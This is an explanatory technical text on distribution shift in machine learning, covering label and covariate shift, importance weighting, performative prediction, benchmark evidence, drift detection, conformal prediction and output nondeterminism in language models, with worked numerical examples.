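Label shift can make a detector's alarms much less reliable without changing its accuracy. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of true cases, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it gives no alarm in 90% of the others. In testing, 500 of 1,000 cases are true. The detector catches 450 of them and gives 50 false alarms, so 90% of its alarms are right.

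In use, only 5% of cases are true. Of 1,000 cases, the detector now catches 45 of the 50 true ones and gives false alarms in 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are right. Its accuracy is still 90%, because it is right about 45 true cases and 855 of the others.

A requirement that accuracy must not fall would therefore miss the problem entirely. It would also favour a useless replacement, since a detector that never gives an alarm would now be right in 95% of cases. It is better to set separate limits on the share of true cases missed and the share of alarms that are false, because these determine what happens to patients and how long staff keep responding. (Accuracy stays exactly constant here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. With 95% and 85%, it would fall from 90% to 85.5%.)

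Hospitals use detectors like this. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. With a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, the model was right in 14.5% of the stays it flagged. When they judged each prediction separately, about 4% of the flags were right.

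Their results also show that label shift rarely occurs on its own. Sepsis was ten times rarer in patients under 34 than in those over 69, at 0.7% of stays against 7.0%. Among the flagged stays, 22.9% were true cases in the young group and 13.7% in the old. If the groups had differed only in prevalence, the figure for the young would have been below 2%. The model's specificity was 99.2% for the young and only 67.8% for the old, presumably because many old patients without sepsis have other illnesses that resemble it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a general pattern in which a test's specificity tends to rise and its sensitivity to fall as a disease becomes rarer. Recalculating the value of an alarm from prevalence alone, as in the example above, can therefore give a result that is far off.

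### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, developers can sometimes correct for the change without collecting new answers. They use importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000. Each old example gets the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

and the error in use equals the average of w(x) · loss over the old data, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

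Suppose 90% of the held-out parcels are matt and 10% are shiny, and the model gets 97% of the matt ones right and 77% of the shiny ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If 40% of parcels in use are shiny, each shiny example gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each matt one 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the weighted accuracy is 89%. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that mistakes on shiny parcels count more.

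The method fails for any kind of input missing from the old data. If no old image shows reflective film, P(x) is zero for images that do, so the weight would require division by zero, and there is no example to apply it to. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states that the method requires every kind of input that occurs in use to occur in the training data too.

Having very few examples is almost as bad. If 10 of 10,000 old images show film, and film makes up 10% of parcels in use, each of the ten gets a weight of 100. A single misread image then lowers the estimated accuracy by one percentage point. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a model trained with such weights can depend on a handful of examples, or even one. A common compromise is to flatten the weights, for instance by taking their square roots, which turns 100 into 10. This makes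 the result steadier but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. Developers also need a way to obtain the weights. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that developers know them exactly.

Reweighting of this kind does not repair concept shift. In the earlier example of the warehouse that changes the meaning of red tape, every old image with the tape still has the label "ordinary". Developers can make those images count ten times as much or not at all, but the label stays the same. If the old data contain both labels for the same kind of image, developers could approximate the new rule by giving more weight to one label, but they would already need to know the new rule to choose the weights.

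### One alarm rate, two explanations

For label shift, the weights are Q(y) / P(y), the new frequency of each answer divided by the old one. Developers don't observe the new frequencies, but they can work them out from the model's own outputs. The detector above gives alarms in 14% of cases after the shift. If a share q of cases is true, alarms should occur at the rate

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14,

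so q = 0.05. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* develops this idea into a general method, which works even with inaccurate models.

But covariate shift would produce the same 14% alarm rate. Suppose the detector responds to a single reading, either high or low, and high readings have become rarer but mean the same as before. Then 90% of alarms are still right, instead of 32%, and about 21% of cases are true, instead of 5%. A third possibility is that there are no true cases left and the detector's specificity has fallen to 86%. The hospital can't tell from the alarm rate which explanation is right, however many alarms it records.

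Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the old distribution and the new inputs perfectly can calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy in use only if some assumption about the shift uniquely determines the new P(y | x). So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data, including their own, works for every kind of shift.

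### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Developers may be willing to settle for an upper limit on the error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known one, for models that choose between two answers. For a model h, it is

error in use(h) ≤ error in training domain(h) + ½d + λ.

The training domain is the population that the training data came from, and developers can estimate the first term with held-out data.

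The second term measures the distance between the domains. Take two rules of the type the developers are training, and compare how often they disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest difference that any pair of rules produces is ½d. This needs no labels. In practice, researchers approximate the distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones: the better it does, the further apart the domains are. (With a finite sample, the bound also includes an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.)

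The third term, λ, is the sum of the errors that the best single rule for both domains makes in the training domain and in use.

An example shows why the three terms are added. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of old inputs, the best single rule is wrong on 1% of old inputs and 2% of new ones, and ½d is 10 percentage points. Wherever the model and the best rule disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5 + 1 = 6% of old inputs. They therefore disagree on at most 6 + 10 = 16% of new inputs. The best rule is wrong on 2% of new inputs, so the model is wrong on at most 16 + 2 = 18% of them.

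Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones for products such as books, DVDs and kitchenware, then tested them on clothing reviews. Classifiers trained on product types more distant from clothing made more errors, which is consistent with the bound. But for books and DVDs the bound gave no useful limit on the error rate, because the estimated distance alone was well above 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. The bound is therefore better for ranking sources of training data than for guaranteeing that a model's error rate stays below a given limit.

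They also assumed that λ was negligible. That was reasonable for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a coat. But they acknowledged that measuring λ requires knowing the error on new data, and that anyone with enough labelled new data to do that wouldn't need to adapt an old model.

The red tape example shows what can go wrong without such labels. Suppose 20% of parcels carry red tape. The model made no errors under the old rule, and the images are the same under the new one, so the first two terms are zero. But any model gives one answer for a parcel with red tape, and that answer is wrong either before the change or after it. So λ is 20%, and so is the model's error under the new rule. If the warehouse had kept the old rule, the images would have been the same but λ would have been zero. Any calculation from old labels and new images would give the same result in both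 cases.

Without new labels, therefore, every guarantee for a model rests on an assumption about the shift. Importance weighting assumes that P(y | x) or P(x | y) has stayed the same, and the Ben-David bound is useful only if one rule works well in both domains. Developers can reduce d by training the model to ignore whatever distinguishes the domains, but that may remove information it needs for the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a newer approach, testable learning, in which the program may reject the new data instead of producing a model for them. This helps when the new inputs look unfamiliar, but parcels with red tape look the same as before. Developers can measure the error rate directly by labelling a random sample of new parcels. With 400 parcels, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

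### Shifts that a system causes itself

Sometimes the model's own outputs change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. A predicted traffic jam, by contrast, becomes less likely when drivers avoid the road.

The usual response is to retrain on the new data, which may or may not lead to stable predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. After retraining, it predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions approach 20%, where they match the results. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable. They proved that retraining reaches a stable model if changes in the model affect the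 data weakly enough and the loss function has a suitable shape. If each extra point of predicted risk raised defaults by more than a point, the predictions would keep climbing towards 100%.

A stable model can still be bad. The bank's predictions are now correct, but its surcharge has raised the default rate from 10% to 20%.

Self-caused shift is defined by its cause, so it can take any of the forms above. In lending, a self-fulfilling prediction changes how many people default, which is label shift, while borrowers who adjust their profiles to look safer change P(x | y), as *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) explains. Self-caused shift also rarely occurs alone, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models it together with outside causes, such as seasons and policy changes.

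When a model's predictions change how patients are treated, monitoring its accuracy can be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, so its measured ability to tell the two groups apart improves. A useful model can also appear to get worse, because a warning counts as a mistake if doctors act on it and save the patient. The paper's proofs cover only a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, but they show that a good score after deployment doesn't establish that a model helps.

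Such a policy can also prevent hospitals from collecting evidence against it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that excludes certain transplant patients from a machine that does the work of their lungs. If the machine improves, the hospital won't notice that these patients could now survive on it, because none of them are put on it. Importance weighting cannot help, since the data contain no examples of these patients on the machine to reweight.

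Deliberate attacks also change the inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, so retraining may only lead the attacker to look for another weakness. The distinction between attack and shift isn't always clear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that attacks can be treated as a reaction to the deployed model, much like a borrower's efforts to raise a credit score. A borrower who pays off a debt to raise the score may have become safer to lend to, in which case the model's answer is still right, whereas forging a payslip changes the input without changing the risk.

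## How much accuracy models lose under shift, and what reduces the loss

Researchers usually measure how much accuracy a model loses in new conditions by testing it on labelled data from those conditions, because estimating the loss without labels requires assumptions about the shift. Models can lose accuracy even on a test set that closely imitates the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) collected a second test set for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check them using the original instructions. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, and the most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

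Recht and colleagues found that the newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most. With 10,000 images, chance explains a difference of only about one point. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

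Larger changes in the data can reduce accuracy more. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from practical uses, tested models that detect tumours in tissue slides. Their average accuracy was 93.2% at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% at a new one. The accuracy of code-completion models fell less, from 75.4% to 67.9% on unfamiliar projects. *WILDS* includes datasets chosen for their large drops and omits others where real shifts did little harm, so these losses are not typical.

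Part of a drop may also occur because the new data is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and dense wheat is harder to count wherever the training images come from. To allow for this, *WILDS* compared models trained on old images with models trained on a mixture of old and new, testing both on the same new images. The first group scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so the shift accounts for about 14 points.

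### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy under shift. On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, whether the model was a large neural network or a much older kind of classifier. For the second ImageNet test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation.

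The line relating models' accuracy before and after a shift is straight only on the scale Miller and colleagues used, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose a shift lowers every model by 0.5. A model with 84% accuracy then falls to 69%, while one with 97.7% falls to 93%. The better model loses 4 points instead of 15, but both models are on the same line. By this standard, a training method adds robustness only if it lifts models above the line.

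Where the line holds, developers can choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to do best under the shift too. They can estimate how accurate the models will be under the shift by labelling some data from the new conditions or by measuring how often the models agree with each other. Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Tumour models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

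### Where the line breaks

A strong overall correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data can hide a large group of cases where the correlation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a new source. Accuracy on familiar and new X-rays had a correlation of 0.86. But using an optimisation program, they picked out 55,000 of the new X-rays on which the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on familiar X-rays tended to be less accurate on these.

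Both can be true. Suppose model A gets 80% of those 55,000 images right and 90% of the rest, while model B gets 82% and 70%. A is more accurate overall, at about 82% against 79%, although B is more accurate on the 55,000, which make up three-quarters of the images.

A program that searches for a reversal may find one by chance. To guard against this, the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. They also found that subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation. The reversal therefore seems real for models of these kinds, but it is less clear what the images have in common. A label for certain conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of them, modestly more than the 61% in the full set.

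One likely cause is shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. If most bags in the training images carry a blue logo, a model can score well by looking for the logo, and it will fail when a supplier prints the logo on boxes. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks show a strong correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy under shift because their shifts don't make shortcuts harmful. If so, the correlation partly reflects which test sets researchers have chosen. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simple class of models, and demonstrates on real data, that noisy training data can also reverse the correlation when the inputs contain irrelevant features.

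Doing well under one shift is also weak evidence that a model will do well under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested whether versions of the language model OLMo2 that did well on one shifted test set also did well on others, after controlling for their accuracy on unshifted data. On two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations between the shifted tests showed no clear trend.

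Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, report that better ordinary scores still go with better scores under shift for a newer kind of model. A tabular foundation model learns from a great many tables. It then reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training. The researchers tested nine such models on three real shifts, in which they predicted:

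- voter turnout in the American South, from data on other regions
- high blood lead in children, across a divide in household poverty
- repayment of home-equity loans, after a change in the share of borrowers who repay.

The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest losses on blood lead and the smallest on turnout.

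This is weak evidence for the line. Two of the nine models have no result for turnout. On the loan data, two versions of the TabICL model did best after the shift despite middling scores before it. The ordinary loan test also had only 278 cases, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 if both outcomes were equally common, while the models' scores ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74. A pure label shift also cannot change the ROC-AUC, because it changes the number of positive and negative cases but not how the model ranks one against the other. The losses on the loan data must therefore come from chance or from some other change that accompanied the label shift.

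### What the 73% in LENS measures

Language models undergo distribution shift whenever users start asking them different things. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports a "73% average loss" under such shifts. This figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost, not a fall in accuracy.

Seegmiller and Preum's framework, LENS, uses real prompts to OpenAI's models and the models' answers. They divided the prompts by month, user group and place. They then trained each of three fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, separately on 27 different portions of the data, which produced 81 trained models. For each of 192 shifts, they compared a model trained on one portion with one trained on data that matched the new prompts. Both models answered 100 new prompts, and another language model,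 GPT-4o, judged which answer was better.

The results behind the average varied widely by type of shift. When the shift was in time, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Two equally good models with the same number of ties would each have lost about 41%, so the disadvantage was slight. The mismatched model lost 87% of comparisons when the shift was across user groups and 88% when it was across places, and won at most 2% in either case.

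That is far too lopsided to be chance, but a loss rate doesn't measure how much worse an answer is. A model whose answers are always slightly worse would lose every comparison. The loss rate was twice as high between user groups as between months, even though the prompts differed less. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, prompts from different user groups scored 0.61 and prompts from different months 0.54. The loss rate was lower between months possibly because the rival model in those comparisons had also trained on the earlier months, so the two models' training data overlapped. Language may have contributed to the losses between places, since one published example from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts.

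### A sepsis model in new hospitals, and record-breaking weather

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did much worse in many hospitals than Epic's own figures suggested. Epic reported a ROC-AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. An external test published in 2021, cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found a ROC-AUC of 0.65. According to Tuttle and colleagues, external results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform in any particular hospital.

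The second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found a ROC-AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Even 0.82 is well above the first version's average, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is uncertain because the studies covered different hospitals, and such scores also depend on how researchers define sepsis and which predictions they count. Most alerts were still false, and performance varied considerably between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

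AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, so a record-breaking event is more extreme than anything in their training data for that place. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model. AI models had beaten HRES on many standard benchmarks, but HRES made smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Because records are rare, these errors barely affect average scores.

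### What developers can do in training

The most direct remedy is to collect training data from more of the conditions that the model will meet. In *WILDS*, adding images from the new conditions raised accuracy on satellite photographs of the region with the lowest accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6%, much as it did for wheat. The training sets were similar in size, so the gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount. This remedy can work for any kind of shift, including concept shift if the input shows which rule applies. But developers need to know the new conditions and obtain labels from them.

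Augmentation imitates new conditions by training the model on altered copies of each image, for example with different brightness or colour, so that it learns to ignore those differences. It suits covariate shifts that developers can simulate, such as new lamps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe it as a way of removing features. This can harm accuracy when the model needs those features. If red tape marks fragile parcels, for example, random colour changes can remove the information that identifies them. For the tumour models, Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation greatly reduced the differences in accuracy at the new hospital but did not eliminate them.

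Worst-group training is for shifts in which groups seen in training become more or less common. The best-known method, Group DRO, gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the largest error. If a model does worst on shiny parcels, which make up 5% of the data, those errors may have little effect on ordinary training, but Group DRO increases their weight. In *WILDS*, Group DRO raised accuracy in detecting toxic comments from 56% to 70% for the worst-off demographic group, still far below the 92.2% average across all comments with ordinary training.

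The method needs group labels and enough examples of each group. In most datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups had only two examples, and scores on the data used to choose between models greatly overestimated later performance. A model that guesses between two answers has a 25% chance of getting both examples right, so if developers try 20 independent settings, at least one such model will almost certainly look perfect on that group.

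Invariance methods try to stop models from relying on shortcuts whose reliability varies between domains. Suppose the shape of a parcel gives the right answer 75% of the time in every warehouse, while a logo gives it 90% of the time in warehouse A and 80% in B. A model trained in the ordinary way on both warehouses will favour the logo, and will fail badly in warehouse C, where the logo is right only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that support the same best decision rule in every training domain, so it should reject the logo and keep the shape. This works only if the shortcut's reliability differs between the training domains. If the logo were right 85% of the time in both A and B, the data would contain no evidence that it was less dependable than the shape.

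These methods have done poorly in broad comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 neural networks to compare eight special methods with ordinary training on seven groups of image datasets. No method improved on ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. On a set of coloured digits built much like the logo example, IRM scored 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training when the researchers chose settings using labelled data from the test domain. When they used data from the training domains instead, both scored about 52%.

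*WILDS* found a similar pattern. The table below includes CORAL, another invariance method, which makes the model's internal features have similar averages and spreads in every domain.

| Task under shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Wild animals, new cameras (score out of 100) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
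| Land use, worst region (accuracy) | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Toxic comments, worst group (accuracy) | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Code completion, new projects (accuracy) | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

The gains of CORAL and IRM on toxic comments came from training the model on more examples of the rarer groups, not from invariance. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that ordinary training may look strong partly because few of these datasets contain the kind of shortcut that invariance methods are meant to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that their version of ordinary training used large networks, augmentation and careful tuning, which might also improve other methods. Still, a developer who does not know which shortcut will change has little reason to expect an invariance method to help.

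### Adapting to new data and retraining

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, using new inputs that nobody has labelled. A simple version recalculates the averages that the network uses to scale its internal signals. If new lamps make every image darker, recalculating the averages cancels much of the change. But if a lorry delivers only large bags, the same correction may make them look like the usual mixture of parcels and cause new mistakes. Other versions make the model more confident in its current answers, which can reinforce errors. Adaptation without labels therefore works best for covariate shifts that leave the mix of correct answers roughly the same.

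Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine unlabelled new inputs with worst-case training. They estimate how answers depend on inputs in each of several portions of the old data, and assume that the new relationship is some mixture of these. They then train the model for the worst mixture within a set limit, while allowing the new inputs to differ a little from the sample. They report better results than existing methods on handwritten digits and on standard tests for shortcuts, especially with very few new inputs. The method cannot prepare a model for a rule that no portion of the old data follows, such as a new meaning for red tape.

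Retraining on newly labelled data can fix concept shift, but adding the new examples to the old ones may not be enough. Suppose the old data contain 10,000 images with red tape labelled "ordinary" and the warehouse adds 100 labelled "fragile". A model trained on all of them will give an image with red tape about a 99% probability of being "ordinary". Developers have to remove the outdated labels, or give them much less weight, while keeping old images whose labels are still correct. How much retraining helps also depends on how fast the data change. In LENS, models with more recent training data had only a small advantage over the others.

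### Noticing a shift

Developers can only retrain a model in time if they notice that something has changed. A drift alarm compares recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones. If 30% of a warehouse's 1,000 daily parcels are normally bags, the model's daily count of bags should have a standard deviation of about 14.5. An alarm that goes off when the count differs from 300 by more than three standard deviations would give a false alarm about once a year. If the warehouse monitors 50 independent quantities, it will get one about every week. A drift alarm can also go off when a new box design changes the images without causing any mistakes. And it can miss a harmful change. If red tape on a parcel takes on a new meaning, the model's answers may become wrong even though neither the images nor the answers have changed.

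Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself without labels for the new data. A method from Garg and colleagues, whose proof about the limits of such estimates appeared earlier, uses the model's confidence. If the model was right on 95% of old images, developers find the confidence level that 95% of those images exceeded. If only 88% of new images exceed it, they estimate an accuracy of 88%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead measures how often pairs of models give the same answer. When models' accuracy on new data follows a straight line against their accuracy on old data, their agreement often follows the same line. Developers can find that line without labels for the new data and use it to estimate a model's accuracy.

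*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten methods rank models by accuracy, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. A score of 1 means the correct order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. On small photographs with artificial damage such as noise and fog, nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7. On each of three datasets with strong shortcuts, at most one did. The confidence method scored 0.95 on the damaged photographs but 0.05 on a set of chest X-rays. The agreement method scored 0.99 on the photographs but −0.53 on the X-rays, so someone who used it to choose an X-ray model would tend to pick a bad one.

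Shortcuts cause this because they make models confidently wrong. In one dataset of faces, most blond people in the training images are women, and models learn to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. Two models that rely on the same shortcut will also agree with each other. Yu and colleagues tested on the worst-off group in each of these datasets. Some of these groups were small (180 images for the faces), so the scores are uncertain. Even a high score would not show that the estimates are accurate, since a method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points can still rank the models perfectly.

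### Letting a model leave cases to a person

A system can also abstain and leave a doubtful case to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain when the model's confidence is low, but confidence alone provides no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by producing a list of possible answers.

Suppose developers set aside 99 labelled parcels that the model did not train on. They score each parcel by how low a probability the model gave the right answer, and take the 90th smallest score as a limit. For a new parcel, the program lists every answer whose score is at or below the limit. If the new parcel comes from the same population, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though its lists are longer. If a list contains both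 "box" and "bag", the arm can leave the parcel to a person.

The guarantee no longer holds when the population changes. Suppose one parcel in ten now arrives in reflective film, which none of the 99 had. If the model has low confidence on these parcels, their lists grow longer and may still contain the right answer. If it misclassifies all of them with high confidence, their lists stay short, and the share of all lists that contain the right answer falls to about 0.9 × 90% = 81%. The people who take over doubtful cases would see few of these mistakes.

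Importance weights can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, provided that the old data include some film-wrapped parcels and developers know the weights. Another approach adjusts the limit as correct answers come in:

new α = α + γ(0.1 − m),

where α is the share of misses that the current limit allows, m is 1 if the last list missed the right answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step. One miss makes the program as much more cautious as nine hits make it less cautious, so in the long run about 10% of lists miss, whatever the shift. But somebody has to supply the right answer after each prediction. The guarantee is also only an average, so the program may make up for constant mistakes on film-wrapped parcels with needlessly long lists for all the others.

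### Whether scale makes the problem fade

An optimistic view is that larger models and wider training data will gradually make distribution shift unimportant. Reflective film, for example, is familiar to a model trained on millions of photographs that show it. Where accuracy under shift rises in line with accuracy on familiar data, the relationship is good evidence for this view. On CIFAR-10, an older set of small photographs, the best model that Recht and colleagues tested lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on new images, while the weakest lost 12.5.

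Wider training data do not always make models more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Miller and colleagues found that pre-training, a first round of training on a large general dataset, changed the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift for wildlife models but not for satellite models. Among the tabular models, those that Loza and colleagues classed as trained on real data scored highest under shift, but their average loss was slightly larger than that of models trained on synthetic data (0.019 against 0.012). This comparison is shaky because the paper puts one model, TabFM, in the first class while describing its training data as synthetic. In LENS, the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one, although each competed against a model of its own size.

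Wide pre-training has not removed shortcuts either. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o and o3. They collected 124 questions where a shortcut leads to the wrong answer, such as one about a picture of someone walking with ski poles. The best models got 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions.

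The researchers built this test from GPT-4o's errors, so it shows that such shortcuts exist but doesn't measure how often they matter. They started with 11,225 errors and confirmed a shortcut in 124 cases, or about 1%, though their strict selection probably missed many others. All 15 models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Further training on varied examples of shortcuts raised one model's score from 35% to 78% on shortcuts it had not trained on, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. The model had apparently relied on shortcuts for some of its correct answers too.

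Scale cannot prepare a model for a rule that changes after training, such as the meaning of red tape. Someone has to notice the change, but many large models can then follow the new rule without retraining. A language model can read the rule in its instructions, and a tabular foundation model can infer it from newly labelled rows.

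## Whether the same input gives the same output

A system that stays accurate through every change described so far can still give different outputs for the same input. Suppose an airline handles refunds with an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a booking database and acts on the results. The agent refuses a customer's request. The customer complains, an investigator submits the same request again, and this time the agent approves it. The investigator can't tell from this whether the agent malfunctioned the first time, whether someone has changed it since, or whether its answer always depended partly on chance.

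### Repeatability, reproducibility and four levels of sameness

In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability is agreement between measurements made under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM's *VIM3 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, lists the conditions for repeatability as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. For example, the spread of readings when one clerk weighs a parcel five times on the same scale shows the scale's repeatability, while the spread when five warehouses weigh it on their own scales shows reproducibility.

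Both terms are relative to a list of conditions, and JCGM asks that a specification list which conditions changed and which did not. This matters for AI because users can't see some of the conditions, such as how many other people are using the same server. A user who sends the same question twice has repeated everything they can control, but an engineer with access to the server's logs might say that the conditions were different.

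Agreement between measurements is also a matter of degree. Another entry, *VIM3 2.15 measurement precision*, notes that people usually express it as a standard deviation. Readings of 5.01 and 5.02 kg agree closely, but there is no obvious way to say how far apart two letters to a customer are. It helps to compare AI outputs at four levels:

| Level | What has to match in the refund case |
|---|---|
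| Bits | Every number the model calculates, to the last binary digit |
| Text | The reply, word for word |
| Decision | Approval or refusal, however the reply puts it |
| Success | Whether the agent handled the request correctly, by whatever steps |

If a model's numerical outputs are identical bit for bit and the software picks words from them in the same way, the text will be identical, and so will the decision it contains. Whether the decision succeeds also depends on outside conditions, since booking the last seat on a flight works only if nobody else has taken it.

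A model's text can vary much more often than its final answers, and its accuracy can stay nearly constant even when some answers change. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with settings that should have produced the same text each time. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The share of correct answers stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, a difference of about four problems. A developer who tracked only this average would have seen almost no change, although a user who asked one of those 33 problems could have received a different answer because the server was busier.

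### Why a model that always picks the likeliest word still varies

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts the next step. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. With scores zᵢ and temperature T, the probability of token i is

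exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and at 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

Output can repeat even when tokens are drawn at random, because the software calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a run repeats exactly if the seed, model, input, token selection method and arithmetic are all the same. At temperature zero, the seed is unnecessary. But the arithmetic often differs between runs because computers round the results of calculations.

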